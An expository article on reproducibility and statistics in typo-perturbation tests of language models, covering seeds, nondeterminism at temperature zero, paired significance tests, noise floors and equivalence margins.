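The same seed can produce different perturbations after a software update. For example, *api random*, a documentation page for the image-editing library imgaug, shows a generator with a seed of 1234. The library uses one kind of NumPy generator with NumPy 1.17 or later and another with earlier versions, so the same code and seed may produce different random numbers. HELM used to put one to three spaces between words and now puts zero to three, so the same random choice can now merge two words.

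Some routines don't offer a seed. LangCheck, a library for testing language-model applications, accepts one for changing capitals and removing punctuation. It lists none for keyboard typos, scanning errors or synonyms, for which it uses another library, nlpaug. A tester could try setting the global random number generators beforehand but would have to check that nlpaug uses them, so it is easier to save the perturbed text.

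The order of perturbations can change the result even when nothing is random. Tran applies two perturbations to "hello world", one that capitalises each word and one that removes the space between two words. Capitalising first gives "HelloWorld", but merging first gives "Helloworld" because only one word is left to capitalise. A report that mentions only "title case and merged words" therefore leaves it unclear which version the model received.

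The order can also change how many errors a prompt contains. HELM looks up misspellings before it changes the spaces. If it merged words first, it would look for "thelibrary" in its list of common misspellings and find nothing, so the final text would have fewer misspellings.

perturber leaves the order to the caller, who passes the output of one call into the next. The caller should also use a different seed for each step. With the same seed, every step would start from the same random numbers, and two rounds of typos might fall in the same place. In HELM, a question gets only one perturbation, and a mixture such as the standard one counts as a single perturbation with its order built in. That gives users less freedom but leaves them one less thing to record.

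### Why one seed is only one sample

Recording the seed makes a run repeatable, but the typos it produces may not be typical. The simple routine described above could make 97 different one-letter typos in "What best describes skin?". Seed 0 puts the typo in "skin", the word the question is about, while seed 1 puts it in "What", which matters much less. The typos in every other question also depend on the seed, so a different master seed would give a different set of prompts and probably a somewhat different score.

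Running the test again with the same seed can't reveal this variation, because the model gets the same 1,172 typos. Any difference between the two scores comes from the model or the system that runs it. Matching scores show that the result is repeatable, but not that other typos would have the same effect. Testing that requires several master seeds, even when each question has its own seed, because the question seeds all come from one master seed.

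A researcher could also choose a seed after seeing the scores. Trying 20 seeds and publishing only the one with the largest drop is a small search for damaging edits, even though each set of typos is random and reproducible. Choosing the seeds before the first run or publishing the results for all of them prevents this.

### What to publish

A seed is useful only with the code and settings that turn it into text. A full record would include the following:

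| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Master seed, and how the program calculates each question's seed | The same master seed gives different typos if the calculation differs |
| Version of the perturbation code, of Python and of the main libraries | Updates can change the generator, the word lists or the routine |
| Every parameter, including defaults, and the unit of the perturbation rate | "10 per cent" could refer to words or to letters |
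| Order of the perturbations | Capitalising before merging gives a different text |
| Original and perturbed texts, with question identifiers | They show what the model received, even if the code no longer runs |

The texts are the most important item because with them another researcher can run the same test on a new model without installing old software, and can look for typos that changed a question's meaning. The other items are still needed to make new prompts in the same way, for example with other seeds or for another benchmark.

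The seed that chooses perturber's typos doesn't control the wording of its 16 model-written perturbations, which include rewording, changes of tone and translation into another language and back. Even if the model's provider offers its own seed, the provider may update or withdraw the model. LangCheck's paraphrasing function also depends on a model and doesn't list a seed. Saved texts are therefore the only safe record of paraphrases, and a tester should generate them once and give every model the same set. If each model got new paraphrases, a difference in scores could come from the wording instead of the models.

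Storage is rarely an obstacle to publishing perturbed prompts. The four compressed archives in RaymondLi's collection take up about 8 megabytes. Licences can be a bigger problem. Tran withheld one perturbation from the public version of perturber because its list of personas is licensed for research only, and some benchmarks don't allow copies of their questions. Published prompts may also end up in a later model's training data. If the texts have to stay private, a researcher can publish a SHA-256 hash of each one. Anyone with permission to use the original questions can then regenerate the prompts and use the hashes to check that they match exactly. Nobody can reliably regenerate model-written paraphrases, so the researcher would have to share those privately.

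## Repeated runs at temperature zero: what the seed does not fix

Saved prompts ensure that two researchers give a model the same text, but the model may still answer it differently each time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. The company set the temperature to zero, which should remove all chance from the answer, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

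All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers repeated the test after changing the model's arithmetic so that the results no longer depended on how many requests the computer was handling at once, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

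To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-service assistant with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The lower the temperature, the more likely the top token is to be chosen.

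| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for details | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, any number below 0.637 selects "look up order", and any number from 0.637 to 0.839 selects "escalate case". The sampling seed starts the generator that supplies these numbers, just as a perturbation seed starts the one that generates typos. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the model writes the same text.

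The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, because it would divide by zero. Programs therefore treat zero as meaning that they should take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding draws no random numbers, so the sampling seed has no effect on it. Something else must have caused the differences among the 80 answers about Feynman.

### How other people's requests change an answer

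Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what happens when a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format:

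- **Small numbers first:** 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- **The 1 earlier:** 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In the more precise 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

A model adds up thousands of numbers to produce each score, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many cores. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch. With a large batch, each core can do all the additions for one part of the work. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the scores.

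Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the way a GPU schedules its parallel tasks. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete, because the operations that models use to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch. Its researchers repeated a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. But one row of a matrix gave a different result when they processed it alone than when they processed it with 2,047 others. A server would therefore repeat its answers if it received the same set of requests, but a user can't control what other people send.

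The tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On a different set-up, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two texts can continue to diverge.

At higher temperatures, a fixed sampling seed doesn't prevent rounding differences from changing the output. In the customer-service example, a random number of 0.6365 selects "look up order". If rounding lowers that token's probability from 0.637 to 0.636, the same number selects "escalate case".

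Some tests, such as Tran's, only compare the probabilities of fixed answer options. In these tests, small differences can't build up from one token to the next, but they can still change which of two nearly tied options is more probable.

### How much the scores vary

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems.

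| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and the largest figure in the table amounts to fewer than three answers. The two DeepSeek models varied most on it, probably because they reason at length before answering, which makes near-ties between possible next tokens more frequent.

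When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ran in bfloat16, more than 90 per cent of its answers on MATH500 differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2 per cent in the 32-bit format. Yet its score had a standard deviation of only 1 point. Many of the differing texts must have reached the same result, or changes from right to wrong cancelled out changes from wrong to right.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities varied between runs. They ran ten questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, 50 times each alongside other questions, on four models and four types of chip. About 90 per cent of the probabilities they recorded varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 points. Almost all the large variations were in probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent.

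The softmax formula explains this pattern. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a probability of 50 per cent, and raising one score by 0.1 increases that token's probability to 52.5 per cent. If one token leads by 5, raising its score by the same amount increases its probability only from 99.3 to 99.4 per cent.

The variation was similar for all four models and chips, and for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' answers vary more because the models have more near-ties or write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is less stable. They suggest that a tester could estimate the risk from the token probabilities in a single run.

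Fu and colleagues, using a single chip, found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues, using two or four, found more with smaller ones. Until somebody resolves this disagreement, a tester can at least use the same hardware and batch size for the baseline and the perturbed run. Even then, typos often add tokens to a prompt, which may change how the program divides its sums.

### Refusals and the judging model

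Rounding is usually a smaller source of variation than sampling. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. A judging model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Temperature | One run agrees with the five-seed verdict | Requests whose label changed between seeds |
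|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 23.6% |

The five-seed verdict is the most common label among the five answers. The single run is one of those five, which somewhat raises its agreement with the verdict. The agreement column uses Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, while the changed-labels column uses Claude 3.5 Haiku.

At a temperature of zero, the seed can't have caused the changed labels. Some came from differences in the text of the answers. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4 per cent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6 per cent. Other changes came from the judge, Claude, which Larsen had left at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical for 154 requests, but Claude gave them mixed labels in nine of those cases. If the same rate applied to all 876 requests, the judge alone would account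 for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed labels. That is only a rough guide, because the other answers may be easier or harder to label. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels in just one of the 643 cases where all five answers were identical.

Low temperatures make results more stable, but they can also hide changes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Miller that evaluating at temperature zero may bias a score, or turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which more runs can't reduce. For example, a typo might lower the probability of a correct one-token answer from 51 to 49 per cent. If another token overtakes it, greedy decoding turns a right answer into a wrong one. A larger drop, from 95 to 55 per cent, leaves the answer right, so the test shows no effect.

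### What each seed controls

Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation in AI systems by where it enters. The table does the same for a perturbation test.

| Source of variation | Seed that controls it | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to the prompt | Perturbation seed | Saving the perturbed prompts |
| Choice of test questions and solved examples | Seed used for the selection | Saving the selection and using it for both runs |
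| Output sampling | Sampling seed, at temperatures above zero | Averaging several runs |
| Numerical computation | None | Arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size, or a 32-bit format |
| Judging model | Its own sampling seed, if it has one, but only for its sampling | A temperature of zero for the judge, and judging some answers twice |
| Silent model updates | None | Using an open model, or recording the exact version and the date |

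A program should use a separate seed for each source of randomness that needs one. If one seed chooses both the typos and the solved examples, changing it to get new typos also changes the examples, and that alone can change the score, as it did for davinci in HELM.

Silent updates are a problem mainly with commercial models. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, note that these models can change while keeping the same version name, and recommend including an open model in every study. They also cite a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI's models and had publicly available materials. Only five had enough material to rerun the study, and none of the five reruns fully reproduced the original results.

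### What providers promise

The main commercial providers don't guarantee identical answers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting for "(mostly) consistent outputs" and a code, `system_fingerprint`, that changes when OpenAI alters its servers. OpenAI has since archived that guide. In its 2026 reference for the same interface, OpenAI recommends a newer interface for new projects and says the available settings can depend on the model. A user on OpenAI's forum calls the seed setting deprecated in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, but the post is not an official statement. A tester should therefore check whether a model accepts a seed before planning a study around it.

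Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed. It also warns that answers are generally less repeatable when a request allows more tokens, perhaps because each extra token is another chance of a near-tie. Anthropic tells Claude users that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero.

People who run an open model on their own machines can get exact repeatability. Thinking Machines Lab published its modified arithmetic and demonstrated it with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a similar program, built on the lab's work to add a deterministic mode. Changing the GPU or the software version can still change the answers.

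Deterministic serving is slower. In the lab's test, with vLLM's normal settings, an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. Didenko and colleagues put the loss of speed at roughly 33 per cent, which would make a job take about one and a half times as long.

Yuan and colleagues report that using the 32-bit format throughout doubles the memory and time needed. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34 per cent less memory than the full 32-bit format, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of its answers differed between set-ups.

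### Identical inputs, identical outputs or the same conclusion

How much of this a tester needs depends on what has to be repeatable. Every perturbation test should be repeatable with identical inputs, which is the easiest goal because it only requires saving the prompts.

Identical outputs help programmers find faults. If a programmer changes the scorer and the total changes, they can rule out a change in the model's answers as the cause. But an answer that is the same on every run isn't necessarily typical. The lab's modified arithmetic always resolves a near-tie the same way, and a different GPU might consistently resolve it the other way.

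For most published claims about robustness, repeated runs need only reach the same conclusion within a margin of error. A good scorer would accept either "Queens" or "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of the city. For this goal, Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting error bars. At a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average AIME'24 score across six set-ups was 1.7 points when each average covered 16 runs and 0.4 points when it covered 64.

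A 2-point drop between one clean run and one perturbed run could easily be noise if a single run's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, as this model's did on MATH500. The difference between two independent runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

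## Fifty changed answers behind an unchanged average: comparing with the baseline

An average score can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In a preview of a larger study, Tran replaced words in ARC-Challenge questions with commonly confused ones, such as "their" with "there". Accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 points, or about ten of the 1,172 questions, yet about fifty of each model's answers changed.

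As in the skin example, Tran edited only the question, and the prompts contained no solved examples. One extra letter changed some answers. When "of" became "off" in "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", a model changed its answer from "wind" to "snow".

That question and the skin question are two of twelve flips that Tran lists as examples. All twelve go from right to wrong, so the list leaves out the answers that improved. If all fifty changed answers had flipped between right and wrong, a model with the average drop would have lost about 30 right answers and gained about 20.

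### Comparing the two runs question by question

To illustrate how to judge such a result, suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right on clean text and 780 right with typos.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong on clean text | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The drop is 2.0 points, but another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. To calculate it, the tester gives each question a value of 1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if its result stayed the same. The average of these values is 0.02, which is the drop. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

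variance = (60 + 40)/1,000 − 0.02² = 0.0996

standard error = √(0.0996/1,000) = 0.010, or 1.0 point

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the drop, from just above 0 to about 4 points.

A tester who treated the two runs as independent would add their separate variances instead:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

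The interval would then run from −1.6 to 5.6 points, and the drop would look like noise. This formula suits two runs on different questions, where one set might happen to be harder. Here both runs use the same questions, so a hard question is usually hard in both and its difficulty cancels out. Two separate sets would need about 3,300 questions each to match the precision of the paired comparison.

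Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" and recommends the paired calculation wherever it is practical. The calculation requires the result for every question, which many published reports leave out. Miller therefore suggests also publishing the correlation between the two sets of marks, which is 0.70 in this example. Readers can then calculate the paired standard error from the correlation and the two separate standard errors.

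McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions that flipped. If typos made no difference on balance, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A hundred tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 is two standard deviations away. The test squares that distance:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 40)²/100 = 4.0

Here b is the number of flips from right to wrong and c the number from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4.6 per cent of the time (p = 0.046), just below the usual 5 per cent threshold. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same test to 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of instructions. It also reports the odds ratio b/c, which would be 1.5 here.

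The formula is an approximation. Counting the coin tosses exactly gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the threshold. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of whether compressing a model makes it less accurate, recommends an exact test that looks only for losses. That test would give 0.028. A one-sided test makes sense for compression, which nobody expects to improve a model, but some perturbations raise scores, so a two-sided test is usually safer for prompts. The tester should choose the version before seeing the results.

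The same 2-point drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the number of flips:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in points | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | below 0.0001 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| 110 | 90 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

Tran's results for confusable words resemble the last row. A split of 30 to 20 gives a χ² of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.16, so results from one model with this split would not show that the edit lowers accuracy.

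### How many answers change without any typos

Suppose the tester reruns the clean prompts with the same settings, and 70 of the 1,000 results flip. These 70 flips are the noise floor, the amount of change that appears without any edit. They can come from sampling, rounding or the judging model. The 100 flips in the typo test therefore don't show that typos changed 100 answers, because a rerun without typos would have flipped about 70 results anyway.

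The tester can use McNemar's test again, this time on which questions flipped, to check whether 100 flips is significantly more than 70. If 20 questions flipped in both comparisons, 80 flipped only with typos and 50 only in the rerun. The χ² is then 30²/130, or 6.9, and the p-value is about 0.009. Typos therefore caused some instability beyond the noise.

But the extra 30 flips are not a count of the questions that typos affected, because a typo can have a large effect without adding any flips. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting a question right on clean text. Two clean runs will disagree half the time. If a typo raised the chance to 100 per cent, a clean run and a perturbed run would also disagree half the time.

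The noise floor doesn't invalidate the evidence for a drop either. Flips caused by noise should split about evenly between losses and gains, so they make the drop harder to detect without biasing the estimate of its size. The 1.0-point standard error already includes them.

Kübler and colleagues measured a noise floor on 25,282 questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Running the same command twice flipped 1.3 per cent of the results, or about 330 questions, while the average moved by only 0.02 points. Changing the hardware or the serving software, which in theory should make no difference, flipped up to 2.8 per cent.

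They then tested compressed versions of the model that store some of its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. One version flipped 8.7 per cent of the results, but its average score rose by 0.04 points. Another flipped 9.0 per cent and lost 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. McNemar's test flags only the second version. An earlier rule of thumb, which treats a flip rate of 5 per cent as significant, would flag both, and a rule that ignores drops of up to 2 points would flag neither.

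Kübler and colleagues conclude that flip rates offer no principled starting point for a test, because nobody knows in advance how many flips to expect from a harmless change. Rerunning the same prompt can supply that number. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the sentiment of 200 film-review sentences on a five-point scale. At a temperature of 0.7, they ran each prompt twice, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". The table shows how often four of the models changed their rating.

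| Model | Same prompt twice | Scale reversed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 10.5% | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% | 0.34 |

Reversing the scale added five points to the rate for both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only GPT-5.4's increase was significant, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was much less consistent to begin with. Six of the ten models showed a significant increase.

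Wang and colleagues argue that the other four are sensitive to the order too, because their ratings also changed at temperature zero, where the researchers attribute every difference to the prompt. But they used the models through an online service, where temperature zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, and this weakens their argument. Rerunning the temperature-zero prompts would show how much of the change was noise.

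Studies may also define flip rates differently. Wang and colleagues count every changed rating, including a change from one wrong rating to another. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of maths problems with new names and number formats, counts only changes from right to wrong. In the worked example, that definition would give 60 flips instead of 100.

### Five sets of typos

All the typos so far come from one perturbation seed. Suppose the tester repeats the test with five seeds and the model scores 78.0, 79.1, 77.2, 78.6 and 77.6 per cent. The average is 78.1 per cent, a drop of 1.9 points from the baseline. The tester would have reported a drop of 0.9 points using only the second seed and 2.8 points using only the third.

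The five scores have a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.76/√5, or 0.34 points. The standard error estimates how far the average would move with five other sets of typos on the same 1,000 questions. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions or the noise in the single clean run.

To include all three, the tester can average each question's marks over the clean runs and over the perturbed runs, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error across the 1,000 differences. Miller gives a formula that shows what contributes to it:

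standard error = √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n]

In this formula, n is the number of questions, K_A the number of clean runs and K_B the number of perturbed runs. Averaged over all questions, the variance of a question's mark from one run to the next is σ_A² on clean text and σ_B² with typos. The quantity ω² measures how much the true drop differs between questions.

The example supplies rough values for all of them:

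- **Clean runs:** 70 flips in 1,000 questions give a variance of 0.07 for the difference between two runs. Each run contributes half, so σ_A² is 0.035.
- **Perturbed runs:** the standard deviation between seeds is 0.0076 as a proportion. Squaring it and multiplying by 1,000 questions gives a σ_B² of 0.058, which includes both the choice of typos and ordinary run-to-run noise.
- **Differences between questions:** the total variance with one run of each kind was 0.0996. Subtracting the other two values leaves about 0.007 for ω².

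| Clean runs | Perturbed runs | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 points |
| 1 | 5 | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 points |

Going from five to 20 perturbed runs barely helps, because the noise in the single clean run remains. Adding four clean runs helps more than adding those 15 perturbed ones. A tester who runs five seeds should therefore also rerun the baseline, even though its text never changes.

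Five runs of the same 1,000 questions also aren't equivalent to 5,000 independent questions. Treating them as independent would give the average perturbed score a standard error of about 0.6 points, when the correct figure is about 1.1. Questions that share a passage cause the same problem within a single run. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages.

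### What each summary hides

The table shows six ways testers summarise such results, applied to the worked example. All except the spread use only the first seed.

| Summary | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 2.0 points | Losses and gains that cancel out |
| Relative drop | 2.5% of the baseline | How many answers were lost |
| Flip rate | 10% | The direction of the changes and the share due to noise |
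| Worst-case score over both versions | 74.0% | Answers that improved |
| Spread over five seeds | 77.2% to 79.1% | The distance from the baseline |
| Cohen's h | −0.05 | The practical cost of the errors |

Schwöbel and colleagues used the relative drop to account for low baselines, but it can mislead. A fall from 4 to 2 per cent is a 50 per cent drop, while a fall from 80 to 60 per cent is only a 25 per cent drop, even though the number of correct answers falls by ten times as much.

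The relative drop causes more trouble when testers calculate it for each question and then average the results. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues point out in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) that the relative change is undefined if the original answer was wrong and a perturbed one is right, because the calculation divides by zero. Researchers usually discard such questions. In the worked example, they would discard all 40 gains and keep all 60 losses, so the average relative drop would be 60/960, or 6.3 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent.

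Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√perturbed score) − 2 arcsin(√original score)

It is defined for every pair of scores, and swapping the scores changes only its sign. It gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores vary less by chance, so a fall from 100 to 80 per cent counts for about twice as much as a fall from 80 to 60.

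Ackerman and colleagues divide h by π to give a range of −1 to 1, and calculate it separately for each question and its perturbed versions. They then average the values both with and without their signs. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 37 to 33 per cent. The signed average was only −0.04, but the unsigned average was 0.15, because many answers changed in both directions. On BoolQ, the score of Google's Flan-UL2 fell from 97 to 95 per cent, and the signed and unsigned averages were −0.04 and 0.04, so nearly all its changes were losses.

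If each question has only one perturbed version, these averages add no new information. Each question contributes −1, 0 or 1, so the signed average is the drop with its sign reversed (−0.02 in the worked example), and the unsigned average is the flip rate (0.10). Cohen's h is more useful when each question has several versions.

The measure has conventional labels, with values between 0.01 and 0.2 called "very small". Ackerman and colleagues consider these thresholds an advantage over the relative drop, because they help a tester decide whether a model is robust. But a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent has an h of −0.19, which counts as very small, although the model makes twice as many mistakes. A hospital or a bank would probably care more about the doubled error rate than the label.

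No single summary is enough, but a short report could give the baseline, the drop with its confidence interval, the numbers of losses and gains, and the number of flips in a clean rerun. A reader could calculate most of the other measures from these.

### Scores near the top and bottom

On four-option questions, random guessing scores 25 per cent, so a model with a baseline of 28 per cent would drop by only about 3 points even if a perturbation reduced it to guessing.

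When accuracy is near 100 per cent, there are too few failures to measure their rate precisely. If a model answers all 1,000 clean and all 1,000 perturbed questions correctly, its true failure rate on perturbed text could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or one question in 330. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated many versions of maths problems, much as *GSM-Symbolic* did, and found that some models failed on certain problems too rarely to measure within the budget. It reports results only where it observed enough failures. A benchmark on which current models score near 100 per cent may therefore show no drop because its questions are too easy, and a harder one might show a drop.

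Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because they cost money to run without helping to detect a change. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and got the same result every time on 5,604 of them. Removing these would have kept 86 and 89 per cent of the flips in two later tests of compressed models. This is riskier when testing typos, since the model may always answer a question correctly on clean text but get it wrong when a key word is misspelt. The drop in accuracy would also be larger on the remaining questions than on the full benchmark, so anyone reporting it would have to explain which questions they left out.

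### Testing many perturbations at once

A tester who tries many kinds of perturbation will probably find a "significant" drop somewhere by chance. If no perturbation has any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm in 36 independent tests with a 5 per cent threshold is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 per cent.

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice testing, makes 36 comparisons per benchmark and adjusts for them with Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Once one fails, neither it nor any of the rest count as significant. The worked example's p-value of 0.046 could pass only if it were the largest of the 36 and all the others had passed.

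To test whether the model got worse at all, the tester can combine the results from all the benchmarks into one test. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to do this. The first adds up the flips from every benchmark, the second uses only the largest standardised drop, and the third combines the p-values. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the first method gave a p-value of 0.21 and the other two gave about 0.01, probably because the damage was limited to a few benchmarks.

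These methods assume that each benchmark has its own questions. Ten kinds of typo applied to the same 1,000 questions break that assumption, because a fragile question may fail under several of them. Holm's method remains valid in that case, so it is the safer choice for comparing perturbations.

### Why "no significant drop" doesn't show robustness

A small test can miss a large drop. Suppose a test of only 200 questions finds 12 losses and 8 gains. The drop is again 2.0 points, but the p-value is now 0.37. The 95 per cent interval runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the model might be losing more than 6 points to typos. The lack of a significant drop therefore doesn't show that the model is robust, because a smaller test is less likely to find a real drop significant.

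Evidence of robustness requires an equivalence margin, which is the largest drop the tester will treat as unimportant. The tester sets it before the test, perhaps at 3 points, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger drop. With a 5 per cent risk of error, the upper limit on the true drop is the observed drop plus 1.645 standard errors.

| Test | Drop | Standard error | Upper limit | Below 3 points? |
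|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run of each kind | 2.0 | 2.2 | 5.7 | No |
| 1,000 questions, one run of each kind | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | No |
| 1,000 questions, five runs of each kind | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | Yes |

The last row assumes that the five clean runs also average 80.0 per cent. The drop in that row is highly significant, at nearly four standard errors from zero, but it is smaller than the margin, so the typos lower the score by less than the tester cares about. Ackerman and colleagues similarly suggest that a confidence interval lying wholly within the "small" range of Cohen's h supports a claim of robustness.

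The margin should depend on how the model is used. Three points may be acceptable for a tool that suggests film titles but far too many for one that reads prescriptions. A margin for the average also allows any number of changes that cancel out. If users need the same answer each time they ask, the tester should also set a limit on flips above the noise floor.

### How many questions, versions and seeds are enough

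The number of questions usually matters most. Under plausible assumptions about how scores vary, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. Detecting smaller drops takes many more. With the worked example's flip rate, one baseline run and one perturbed run, a true drop of 2 points would have about an even chance of reaching significance on 1,000 questions. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 1,950 questions.

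With five clean and five perturbed runs, about 500 questions would be enough, but that takes 5,000 answers in total, compared with 3,900 for one run of each kind on 1,950 questions. Adding questions is therefore more efficient than repeating runs, if more questions are available. Many benchmarks have a fixed size, however, and then repeated runs are the main way to gain precision. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, running each of the two models ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

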